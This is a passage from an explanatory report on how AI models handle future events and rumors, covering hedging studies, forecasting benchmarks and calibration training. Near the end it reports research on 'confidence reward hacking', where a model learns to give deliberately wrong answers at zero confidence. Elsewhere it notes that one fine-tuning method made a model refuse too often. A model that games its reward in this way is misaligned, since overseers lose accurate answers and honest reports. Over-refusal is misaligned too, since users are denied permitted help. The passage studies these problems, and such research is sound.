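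The last sentence of the answer could give more detail for a user who needs to plan. Once introduced, the bill would have to pass the House and the Senate and would normally need the president's signature. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. If the bill were introduced in December, it would therefore probably be reintroduced in the new Congress, and an assistant that treated the December introduction as the start of a steady process would mislead the user.

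### Do readers notice expressions of uncertainty?

One objection to this pattern is that readers ignore cautious wording or find it tiresome. OpenAI's release notes support the second complaint. In March 2026, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce unnecessary caveats and "dead ends", citing user feedback. Anthropic had addressed the same concern earlier by limiting caveats to one sentence per response in one prompt for Claude Haiku 3.5.

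Readers have good reason to ignore a warning that appears everywhere. Let *w* be the share of an assistant's dates that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong dates that carry a warning, and *b* the share of right dates that carry one. Then:

probability that a date with a warning is wrong = *wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*)

Suppose 20 percent of the dates an assistant gives are wrong. If every date carries a warning, the warning doesn't help the reader identify the wrong ones. If the assistant instead warns about 80 percent of the wrong dates and 10 percent of the right ones, 67 percent of the dates with a warning are wrong, compared with about 5 percent of those without one. The sentence "my information may be outdated" is useful only if the assistant leaves it out when it has just read the official schedule.

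Experiments show that people react to expressed uncertainty, but the effect depends on how the assistant words it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some alone and others with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. They still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

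That last result suggests a weakness in the five-part pattern, which mostly describes the evidence rather than the assistant's own doubts. A reader may pass over "OpenAI has not confirmed this" more easily than "I don't know". But a user who reads only "I don't know" can't tell whether somebody else knows, and doesn't learn that the company itself hasn't confirmed the claim. An assistant can use both, as in the GPT-5.6 answer, where it reports what OpenAI has published and then admits that it can't trace the rumors.

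*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reported a less encouraging result. People relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not the answers contained expressions of certainty. Readers seem to take plain statements as confident ones. If so, an assistant that drops "according to a rumor" to save space is presenting the rumor as fact.

More hedging is not always better, according to *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025). In the study, 156 people played the word-guessing game Codenames with advice from a language model that sounded very sure, moderately sure or unsure. People whose advice sounded moderately sure trusted the model more, were more satisfied and played better than the others. The study also varied the accuracy of the advice, which left only about 26 people in each of its six groups. The best amount of hedging may also be different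 for a question about a tax deadline, where the stakes are much higher than in a game.

Naming who made a claim appears to help readers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 people who used a model's answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. When the answers came with sources, people relied less on the wrong ones.

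The length of an answer can also affect how much people trust it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025) that people overestimated how often a model was right when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewriting the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence reduced the overestimate. Three paragraphs of background on a rumored phone may therefore make the rumor more convincing, even if each paragraph is accurate.

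Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, for *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). Readers noticed when an article described a number as uncertain, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly. Most of the drop came when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. If a company has promised a launch "between March and May", the assistant should keep that range instead of replacing it with "probably sometime in spring".

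These experiments used questions that already had answers, or a game with a known solution. They didn't test whether readers distinguish "scheduled", "reported" and "rumored", or would wait to buy a phone because of a date that an assistant had called unconfirmed. Researchers could test this simply and directly by showing different groups the same launch date with different wording and asking each person whether they would buy the current model or wait.

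### Does discussing a rumor spread it?

Even a cautious answer repeats the rumor, and repetition can make a claim more believable. In *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news* (2018), Pennycook, Cannon and Rand showed people fake-news headlines that had circulated on Facebook. Seeing a headline once made people rate it as more accurate, even a week later. This happened even when the headline was labeled as disputed by fact-checkers. A reader could likewise remember a rumored launch date and forget that it was a rumor.

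Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick found a more reassuring result in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020). In three experiments with 1,718 people, they corrected false claims that the participants had never heard. A week later, these people believed the claims no more than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. So repeating a falsehood appears safe if the correction is clear.

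The two results apply to different questions about the future. If a user asks about GPT-6.1 Astra in December, the assistant can give a clear correction by saying that OpenAI dropped the release. It can't correct an unresolved rumor this way, because the rumor may be true. It can only attach a label, and labels did not stop the effect in Pennycook's study.

The assistant should limit which rumors it repeats. A user who asks about a rumored phone has already heard that the phone may exist, so confirming that there are such rumors tells them little new. Telling them about a rumored price, color and camera that they didn't ask about exposes them to new claims. The assistant also shouldn't mention rumors about a phone's possible successor when the question doesn't need them, such as when someone asks how to connect their current phone to a printer.

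People can also republish an assistant's answer, as 快科技 did with GPT's guesses about OpenAI's conference. Someone copying an answer can easily leave out a qualification that is in a separate sentence at the end. If the source is in the same sentence as the date, as in "*Fortune* reported that the preview would come within days", they have to rewrite the sentence to remove it.

An assistant should be willing to discuss rumors, even though refusing would avoid these problems, because a user who asks about a rumor often has a decision to make. If the assistant refuses, the user may turn to the forum where the rumor began, where the date appears without any qualification. Wikipedia can exclude rumors because its readers can look elsewhere, and because an encyclopedia article doesn't have to help anybody decide what to buy this week.

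An assistant can usually help with the decision without settling whether the rumor is true. Suppose someone's laptop has broken and they have heard that a new model is coming next month. The assistant can say that the manufacturer hasn't announced one, and that a person who needs a laptop for work this week should buy one now. It can add that the user should check the shop's return period, because they can still exchange the laptop if the new model is announced within it. For users who also want to know how likely the rumor is, the assistant could add a probability.

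## Should an assistant give its own forecast?

Someone with a broken laptop may want to know how likely a rumored new model is. If the assistant answers with a probability, it adds its own claim to those it has found.

### Three statements about March

Suppose the user can wait for the new laptop until the end of March. The assistant's answer could contain three statements that sound alike:

- "The company says March." This is true if the company has said so, even if the laptop arrives in June. The user can check it on the company's website.
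- "Outlets report March." This is true if news outlets have published it, whether or not their sources were right. The user can check it by reading the articles.
- "I estimate a 60 percent chance of March." No document can confirm this. Neither can the launch, because events with a 60 percent chance fail to happen four times out of ten. The user would have to see how the assistant's earlier estimates turned out.

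A forecast also needs a precisely defined event. "March" could mean that the company will announce the laptop by March 31 or that shops will have it by then, and the two can have very different probabilities.

Kalai's confidence targets set when a model should answer, whereas a model that gives a forecast states the probability and leaves the decision to the user.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure is the Brier score, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

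Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

If the assistant gives a 60 percent chance that the laptop will be on sale by March 31, and it is, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it isn't, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, which is worse.

Exaggerating makes the expected score worse. If the chance really is 60 percent, an honest forecast scores 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 on average, while a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. But 0.24 is hardly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent, so a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still provide little information. To score well, a forecaster has to know enough to give some launches a 90 percent chance and others a 10 percent chance.

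ForecastBench, the best-known test of AI forecasting, publishes its results on a different scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always forecasting 50 percent gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The post claimed that the index also rewards honest forecasts. When a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that this was an error. If a single event has a 60 percent chance, forecasting 100 percent gives an expected index of 60, while the honest forecast of 60 percent gives 52. The institute says the error doesn't affect the ranking.

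### How well do models forecast?

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

AI models overtook the public before they rivaled superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reported that the median forecast of ordinary participants fell from second place to 22nd within a year. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) notes that Cassi's system had an index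 of 76.6 on market questions in August, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

The superforecasters gave those answers in July 2024, and the institute relies on statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) adds that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges that the old baseline is a weakness and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

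The forecasting site Metaculus has professionals and bots answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Some of the questions resemble what users ask assistants, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15, 2026 (*FutureEval Spring Results*).

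These results overstate how well the assistant on a user's phone would forecast, for two reasons. First, the leading systems are programs that split a question into parts, run many searches and combine several models. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes such systems as slower and more expensive than an ordinary chatbot. Second, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market's price for each market question, and Dominus calculated that repeating this price would earn an index of about 70.9. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is close to the score for always answering 50 percent. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. There is often no market for questions about a rumored laptop, so an assistant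 has no price to use.

Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested more ordinary setups in *ForecastGym*. They took 150 questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 and saved search results every two days while the questions were open. The models read these results but didn't see the market price. The table gives Brier scores for the last forecast before each event.

| Forecaster | With search results | Without search results |
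|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.208 | 0.266 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 |
| Market price | 0.176 | not applicable |

Every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent without search results and better with them, but even then none matched the market. Changing the search provider moved Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 that separated the four main models.

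When the models' forecasts were much worse than the market's, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading the information they had. For one album, the search results contained sales projections of at most 46,000, while the market put the chance of more than 50,000 sales near 100 percent. The album sold 61,000. In a case of misreading, the question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. The models had information that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three of them put the chance at 43 to 60 percent, compared with the market's 6 percent.

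An older test found that models' forecasts from memory were less accurate for later events. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) describes *Daily Oracle*, a set of almost 30,000 questions that a model wrote from news articles published between January 2020 and September 2024. One asked for the starting price of Google's Pixel 8a phone. Over that period, the tested models' average accuracy fell from 58.3 to 44.7 percent on questions with four options and from 64.7 to 51.7 percent on true-or-false questions, barely better than a coin toss. The earlier events were in the models' training data and the later ones increasingly were not, so the decline reflects a shift from remembering to predicting. Giving the models older news articles helped, but accuracy still declined. The test counted refusals as errors, so the scores somewhat understate how well the models predicted.

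### Do a model's probabilities agree with one another?

If an assistant puts the chance of a launch by March at 60 percent, it should put the chance of no launch by then at 40 percent and the chance of a launch by June at 60 percent or more. Users who ask only one question can't see whether an assistant's forecasts contradict each other, but researchers can test for this without waiting for the outcome.

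Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) checked language models' forecasts against ten rules of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured a contradiction by how much a trader could earn from it without risk. If a model gives each of two parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both at those odds and profit no matter who wins. Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast more accurately, and for some rules the correlation was above 0.9. But when the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, accuracy didn't improve.

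Contradictions were still large in a newer model, GPT-5.1. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave it a search tool and asked separately for the probability of an event and of its opposite. The sum typically missed 100 percent by about 22 points (the mean squared error was 0.047, and √0.047 ≈ 0.22). When the researchers split a question into three or more exclusive outcomes, the sum typically missed by about 47 points. An assistant that estimates the chance of a launch in each month separately could easily give probabilities that add up to far more than 100 percent.

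Yuan's team then trained a small model to revise the forecasts on related questions after reading them and the reasoning behind them. This reduced the typical miss for opposites to about 7 points and improved the Brier score by 9 percent. Without the reasoning, the score improved by less than 3 percent. A model without this training removed every contradiction but made the forecasts 4 percent worse. So if an assistant's forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but consistency is only weak evidence that they are right.

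### How often do announced dates slip?

For a scheduled event, an assistant can start with the base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened on time. Ethan Mollick's *The dynamics of crowdfunding* (2014) provides one for products that small makers finance through Kickstarter. More than 75 percent of the design and technology projects he examined delivered later than promised.

Suppose a user has backed a gadget that its maker promises for March. The base rate gives it at most a 25 percent chance of arriving on time, or odds of 1 to 3. Now the maker posts photographs of finished units leaving the factory. If makers who deliver on time are five times as likely to post such photographs at this stage as makers who don't, then:

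odds after the photographs = (1/3) × 5 = 5/3

That is a probability of about 63 percent. The base rate comes from data, but the factor of five is a guess. With a factor of two, the probability would be 40 percent.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the arithmetic. A Kickstarter maker is often building a first product, so Mollick's figure is a poor guide to a large manufacturer's launch or OpenAI's price increase on March 1, 2027. The organization's own record is better, if it is long enough. For *k* dates kept out of *n*, a simple estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

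probability that the next date holds = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

A company that has kept 18 of 20 announced dates would get 86 percent, and one that has announced only two dates and kept both would get 75 percent instead of 100.

The count has to include canceled events, which are easy to miss because nobody writes about their launch. It shouldn't include plans that the company never announced, such as the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Events are also sometimes moved earlier, as Arizona's 2026 primary was, so someone planning around a date needs to know how likely the event is to happen on that date, not just by then.

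### Why users might need a number

The main argument for a forecast is that it helps people plan. Suppose renting a laptop until the end of March costs $60, and having the new model instead of the old one is worth $150 to the user. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a launch by then is above 40 percent (60/150). At 60 percent, waiting gains $30 on average, and at 10 percent it loses $45. Calling the launch "unconfirmed" would be accurate in both cases, but the user needs an estimate of the probability to decide.

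Users will still form their own estimates if an assistant doesn't give a forecast. A user who reads that several newspapers expect a March launch will probably treat it as likely, without knowing how often such reports turn out to be wrong. An assistant making a forecast can at least take the company's record into account. A low forecast can also discourage users from waiting, because a 5 percent chance is a much clearer warning than a statement that the company hasn't commented.

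### What can go wrong

Websites can publish an assistant's forecast, as one did with GPT's guesses about OpenAI's conference, and readers may treat it as more than a forecast. "ChatGPT expects a March launch" is a tempting headline. The risk is greater when the assistant's own developer makes the product, because readers may mistake an estimate for a leak.

Even an accurate quotation goes out of date quickly. Suppose an assistant gives a 60 percent chance of a launch in March and considers each day equally likely. If nothing has happened by the end of March 25, only six of the 31 days remain:

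(0.6 × 6/31) / (0.6 × 6/31 + 0.4) ≈ 0.22

The forecast has fallen from 60 percent to 22 percent without any news, so an assistant should date each forecast and calculate a new one when the user asks again. Tao and colleagues found that models' scores barely improved as events came closer, so users shouldn't assume that a forecast made closer to the event is better.

A numerical forecast can also seem more precise than the assistant can justify. When Claude Sonnet 5 gave a probability of around 5 percent in *ForecastGym*, the event happened 38 percent of the time. Words such as "unlikely" hide the same error and are vaguer, but a user may rely more heavily on "5 percent". A range such as 50 to 70 percent is more honest than 62 percent if past results support its width, but rounding alone wouldn't have corrected Claude's forecasts.

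Forecasts could also affect the events they are about. If many people receive similar numbers from the same model, they may buy or sell together. An assistant that relies on market prices could then treat the resulting price change as new evidence. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system that relied heavily on market data predicted US interest rate decisions only as well as the market did.

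The evidence on whether people can profit from such forecasts is mixed. Alexander met a founder who said an AI forecaster had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and he believes the claim. In *ForecastGym*, none of the tested trading strategies made a significant profit. But even unprofitable forecasts can move prices if enough people trade on them.

An election forecast might persuade people that their vote won't matter. Polls and prediction markets can have the same effect, so an assistant's forecast isn't uniquely harmful. But knowing the probability that a candidate will win is of little practical use to a voter, whereas a shopper can use a forecast to decide when to buy. The argument for volunteering a forecast is therefore much weaker for elections.

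### When a forecast is worth giving

The case for a forecast is strongest when a user has a private decision to make, the event has a clear deadline, and the assistant can find a relevant record or market. If there is an active market, the assistant should usually name it and report its price and the time of that price. The user can check the price, and in *ForecastGym* market prices were more accurate than any of the models. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on 293 other questions, where the market price had a Brier score of 0.116 and the best model had 0.195.

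If there is no market but the assistant has searched, it could answer the laptop question like this:

> The company hasn't announced this laptop. One newspaper reports a March launch, citing suppliers. As of December 5, I estimate a 50 to 70 percent chance that it will be on sale by March 31. A regulatory filing by the end of January would make that more likely.

The last sentence tells the user when to ask again. *CruxBench* calls a question about such an event a crux, and measures its value by how much the answer should reduce uncertainty, using the same entropy *H* that Dhingra's team used:

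value of a crux = *H*(now) − average *H*(after the answer)

Suppose the chance of a launch is 60 percent now, and would be 90 percent with a filing and 30 percent without one. If a filing is as likely as not, learning whether it happens reduces the uncertainty about the launch from 0.97 bits to an average of 0.68, so the filing is worth watching for. Models are not yet good at finding such events. Even the best of the eight models that *CruxBench* tested only narrowly beat a baseline that used random times.

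The case against giving a forecast is stronger when the assistant can't search, when the user plans to publish the answer, or when the event has no useful precedent. Without search, the models in *ForecastGym* did worse than always forecasting 50 percent. In these situations, the assistant should give the event's status and explain why it has no reliable estimate. If the user still insists on a number, the assistant can give a wide range and say that it is a guess.

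## Can training make models mark future claims as unconfirmed?

A rule in a system prompt works only if the developer includes it and the model follows it. Training could teach the model to mark future claims as unconfirmed without such a rule. Researchers have trained models to reject false premises, answer as of a chosen year, withhold facts newer than a given date, and report their confidence accurately. None of this research trained a model to distinguish a scheduled launch from a rumored one, but some of the methods could be adapted to do so.

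### Examples of corrected questions

The simplest method is to show a model questions with good answers and train it to produce similar ones. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) did this for questions with false premises. Its dataset, FalseQA, contains 2,365 of them, such as one asking for a list of software developed by Edison. Each is paired with a question that has a true premise and as few changes as possible, such as Bill Gates in place of Edison, so a model can't spot the false premises from the style of the question. Each false premise comes with an explanation of what is wrong.

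Before any such training, large models such as GPT-3 compared the size of tigers' eggs with that of chickens' eggs. When asked directly, most of these models answered correctly that tigers don't lay eggs. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had the knowledge but didn't use it when a question assumed the opposite.

They trained a model to write "tricky question" or "true question" first, and then an explanation or an answer. The table shows the results for MACAW-11B, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. The last two columns come from a separate set of ordinary science questions, and the final column scores answers out of 100 by their overlap with reference answers.

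| Training | FalseQA questions classified correctly | Ordinary questions wrongly flagged | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 0% | 55.0 |
| 256 pairs | 79.2% | 23.9% | 23.9 |
| 256 pairs, with ordinary questions mixed in | 77.9% | 1.8% | 30.4 |
| 1,187 pairs | 87.1% | 12.6% | 32.3 |
| 1,187 pairs, with ordinary questions mixed in | 86.7% | 1.4% | 49.1 |

A few hundred pairs were enough to teach the model the behavior, but it then flagged almost a quarter of the ordinary questions. Mixing ordinary questions into the training, a technique called replay, nearly eliminated these false alarms. Replay did not fully restore the quality of ordinary answers, which stayed far below the original level with only 256 pairs.

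*The Art of Saying No* (Brahman, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach with CoCoNot, a dataset covering several kinds of request that an assistant shouldn't simply fulfill, including those with false premises and those that nobody can answer. Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters on these examples made the model refuse too much and weakened its other abilities. Training a small set of added parameters instead gave a better balance.

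A later study, *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), found that training on examples can even make a model less willing to abstain. It used questions about the past, each paired with a text, and some of the questions had no answer. One asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. She had divorced in 1965, so the right response is "No Answer", but GPT-4o named a man. After training on example answers, including abstentions, a small Qwen model wrongly declined fewer answerable questions but also recognized fewer of the unanswerable ones.

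Rebuttals like those in FalseQA also work better for settled facts, such as that Edison never wrote software, than for product news, where "there is no such phone" can become false a month later. A model trained only on rebuttals could learn to deny whatever it doesn't recognize, including products released after its cutoff.

### Training a model for a particular year

Another approach tries to make a model use its newest knowledge. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) generated 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts as of 2019.

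The researchers fine-tuned the largest Llama 2 model on 5,000 questions paired with the answers that were correct in 2022. The questions didn't mention the year, so the model had to learn to give 2022 answers by default. They chose questions the model already had some chance of answering correctly, because training it on facts it had never learned could encourage it to make things up.

The model's score for 2022, again measured by word overlap, rose from 17.2 to 27.9 out of 100. Adding the year and a few examples to the prompt raised it to 27.4, so fine-tuning was barely better than prompting. But with fine-tuning, users didn't have to supply the year. When the researchers instead trained a model on answers from random years, its answers didn't shift toward recent years, so the gain didn't come from practice with the format.

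A third version is more relevant to unconfirmed claims because it dates its answers, and a user who reads that an answer dates from 2020 knows to check it. For each training question, Zhao and colleagues looked for the latest year whose answer the model seemed to know, then trained the model to begin its reply by naming that year as the date of its latest knowledge. This version scored 25.7 for 2022, slightly less than the version fine-tuned to that year, but more of its answers had been right at some point since 2000.

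Such a label gives the age of the model's knowledge but not the strength of the evidence. "As of 2021, the launch is planned for 2023" could rest on a company's announcement or on a forum post. This kind of fine-tuning also can't add events from after the cutoff. Van Adrichem's team found that changing the year a model states doesn't reliably change the year its grammar implies.

### Judging an answer against a date

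Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, trained models to check whether an answer fits a given date. Their method, Temporal Critique Fine-Tuning, is meant to prevent temporal leakage. If someone asks for a description of Twitter as of May 2015, for example, the model shouldn't mention Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of the company.

Their definition of leakage gives each fact *f* a time τ(*f*), when people could first verify it. If *t* is the assumed date, a fact is allowed when τ(*f*) ≤ *t*. A short answer leaks if it gives the true outcome of an event that happened after *t*. For a longer text with *n* separate claims, the measure is a share:

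leakage = number of claims with τ(*f*) > *t* / *n*

Prompts alone control leakage poorly. Models leaked less when told to use only information from before a date than when told to assume it was that date, although the two instructions mean the same thing. They also leaked less when the instruction came before the question than when it came after.

#### Why not just train on good answers?

Ding and colleagues argue that imitation can't solve the problem because whether an answer is acceptable depends on the date it is meant for. "Elon Musk acquired Twitter" is acceptable for 2023 but not for 2020. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only acceptable answers, so the training data contains no leaks (answers that use information from after the intended date) and nothing to show why they are wrong.

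The argument is a little too strong, because the training prompts include the date and a model could learn from many examples how the answer depends on it. In the paper's experiments, imitation cut the smaller model's leakage on short questions by more than half. But the model still leaked in over a third of its answers, so imitation worked less well in practice.

#### The data and the objective

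The short questions ask for the exact date of an unexpected event. The researchers made 12 versions of each by combining three assumed dates (1, 14 and 30 days before the event), two wordings of the restriction, and two positions for it (before or after the question). This produced 9,072 examples, which implies 756 original questions. A second task asks for several facts about a topic, written in the style of Wikipedia, and has four versions of each prompt.

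GPT-5.4 served as the teacher. It received a question, an assumed date and a candidate answer, and wrote a short critique ending in a verdict of right or wrong. One question was when rescuers brought a boys' football team out of a flooded cave in Thailand, to be answered using only information available up to June 10, 2018. The candidate answer, July 10, 2018, is correct, but the teacher marked it wrong because nobody could have known it a month earlier.

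The smaller model then learns to reproduce the teacher's judgment:

loss = −log *p*(critique | question, date, answer) − log *p*(verdict | question, date, answer, critique)

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the teacher's critique and verdict. The critique comes first, so the verdict can build on its reasoning. The model answers users' questions without writing a critique, and the researchers rely on what it learned as a critic to change those answers.

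#### Results

The table compares this method with imitation and with no extra training. Accuracy is the share of claims in the longer answers that are correct and could be verified by the assumed date.

| Model and training | Leakage, short questions | Leakage, longer answers | Accuracy, longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, none | 76.8% | 21.8% | 61.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, imitation | 35.5% | 20.8% | 62.2% |
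| Qwen 2.5 7B, critique | 0.8% | 14.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, none | 69.8% | 23.3% | 69.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, imitation | 20.8% | 16.3% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, critique | 5.8% | 11.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4, none | 22.3% | 13.3% | 81.4% |

The paper's headline figures are average reductions in leakage, compared with the untrained models, of 41.89 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 37.79 for the larger one. Each figure is the mean of the reductions on two tasks. For the smaller model, leakage fell by 76.00 points on short questions and 7.78 points on longer answers. Compared with imitation, the average reductions are about 21 points for the smaller model and 10 for the larger one.

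The results on short questions are less convincing than they look because every assumed date falls before the event. A model that always answered "I don't know" would score perfectly. The 12 versions vary the wording but never reverse the verdict, although Ding and colleagues mainly argue that the verdict depends on the date.

The longer answers are a better test because a model can't do well by refusing. In those answers, leakage fell while accuracy rose. When the critiques checked only whether claims were true, leakage went back up to 22.0 percent, so the attention to dates seems to have reduced leakage.

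#### Withholding a fact and labeling a rumor

This training teaches a model to hold back later facts that it knows, which would help researchers replay old questions. An assistant talking to a user in the present has no knowledge of the future to hold back, so it has to judge how well the available evidence supports a claim.

The definition of leakage doesn't cover whether a claim has that support. If someone posts an invented launch date on a forum on June 20, an assistant can find the post on June 22. Checking when the claim appeared would not reveal that it had no source.

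The instructions for the longer answers are closer to what an assistant needs. The teacher must accept a claim that an event was scheduled or planned if people knew this at the time, but reject a claim that it had already happened. One candidate answer, written as of January 1, 2020, claimed that the Olympic torch relay in Japan "began on March 26, 2020". The teacher rejected this and noted that "scheduled" would have been acceptable. In fact, the relay didn't begin that day, because organizers had just postponed the Games. A model can learn the difference between a plan and an event from this example, but it would need other examples to learn to tell an official plan from a rumored one.

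### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kalai and colleagues argue that if only correct answers earn points, a model gains by guessing. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 changes the scoring so that the model also has to state its confidence honestly.

The best-known method is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, from *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. With *c* = 1 for a correct answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one:

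reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The second term is the Brier score. Suppose a model's most likely answer has a 20 percent chance of being right. With a stated confidence of 0.2, the average reward is 0.2 × (1 − 0.64) + 0.8 × (0 − 0.04) = 0.04. With a stated confidence of 0.9, it is 0.2 × (1 − 0.01) + 0.8 × (0 − 0.81) = −0.45. In general, when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance *p* of being right, the average reward is *p*². The reward is therefore highest on average when the model gives its most likely answer and states that answer's actual chance of being right.

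*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* derives the same formula differently. It starts with Kalai's confidence targets, rescales the rewards and averages them over every target from 0 to 1.

Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table gives calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

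| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model learned to judge its own answers with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar datasets it was still better calibrated than the others, but its confidence was off by 21 points on average. The datasets cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense, and none is about future events.

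Poor calibration can affect whether users check a model's answers. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article about the method, points out that a model that claims 95 percent confidence but is right half the time gives users no reason to seek a second opinion.

#### When the reward backfires

A small change to the formula can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose, which Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. If the Brier term counts double, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right gets an average reward of 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative when *p* is between 0 and one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of 0, so the model does better by doing this on any question it would probably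 get wrong.

In the experiments, this happened mostly on hard questions. A small Qwen model trained only for correctness answered 21.0 percent of the hardest HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 20.3 percent with the RLCR formula and 9.6 percent with the doubled term. On the easiest questions, the doubled term lowered the score from 62.7 to 53.0 percent. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

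For a phone without a launch date, "Unknown" would be a good answer. The reward scores it as a wrong answer given with suitably low confidence, because it assumes that every question has a correct answer. Tan and colleagues leave open whether a model that lacks information should say so with full confidence or guess with almost no confidence.

The first option suits launch dates better. An assistant that has checked the company's website can be quite sure that "The company has announced no date" is true. "October 14, with 3 percent confidence" may be well calibrated, but it spreads a date that has no source.

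Newer methods address other weaknesses. *UCPO*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, scores definite and uncertain answers in separate groups and adjusts the reward for uncertainty as the model improves. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a model's confidence across many questions. If a user tolerates errors in 5 percent of answers, for example, the training rewards confidence scores that let the model answer as many questions as possible within that limit. A second reward encourages finely graded scores, because models tend to repeat a few round numbers.

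### Rewarding abstention

Zhou and colleagues rewarded abstention directly. A correct "No Answer" earned 1 point, an exact answer earned 2, and a partly matching answer earned less. Answering an unanswerable question or declining an answerable one earned nothing. They first trained the model on examples of step-by-step reasoning, then trained it further with these rewards.

The trained Qwen model, with only 1.5 billion parameters, gave exact answers to 43.4 percent of the easier questions and 35.8 percent of the harder ones, compared with 40.0 and 30.0 percent for GPT-4o. It recognized more of the unanswerable easier questions than the model trained on examples alone, but on the harder questions it mostly speculated instead of abstaining.

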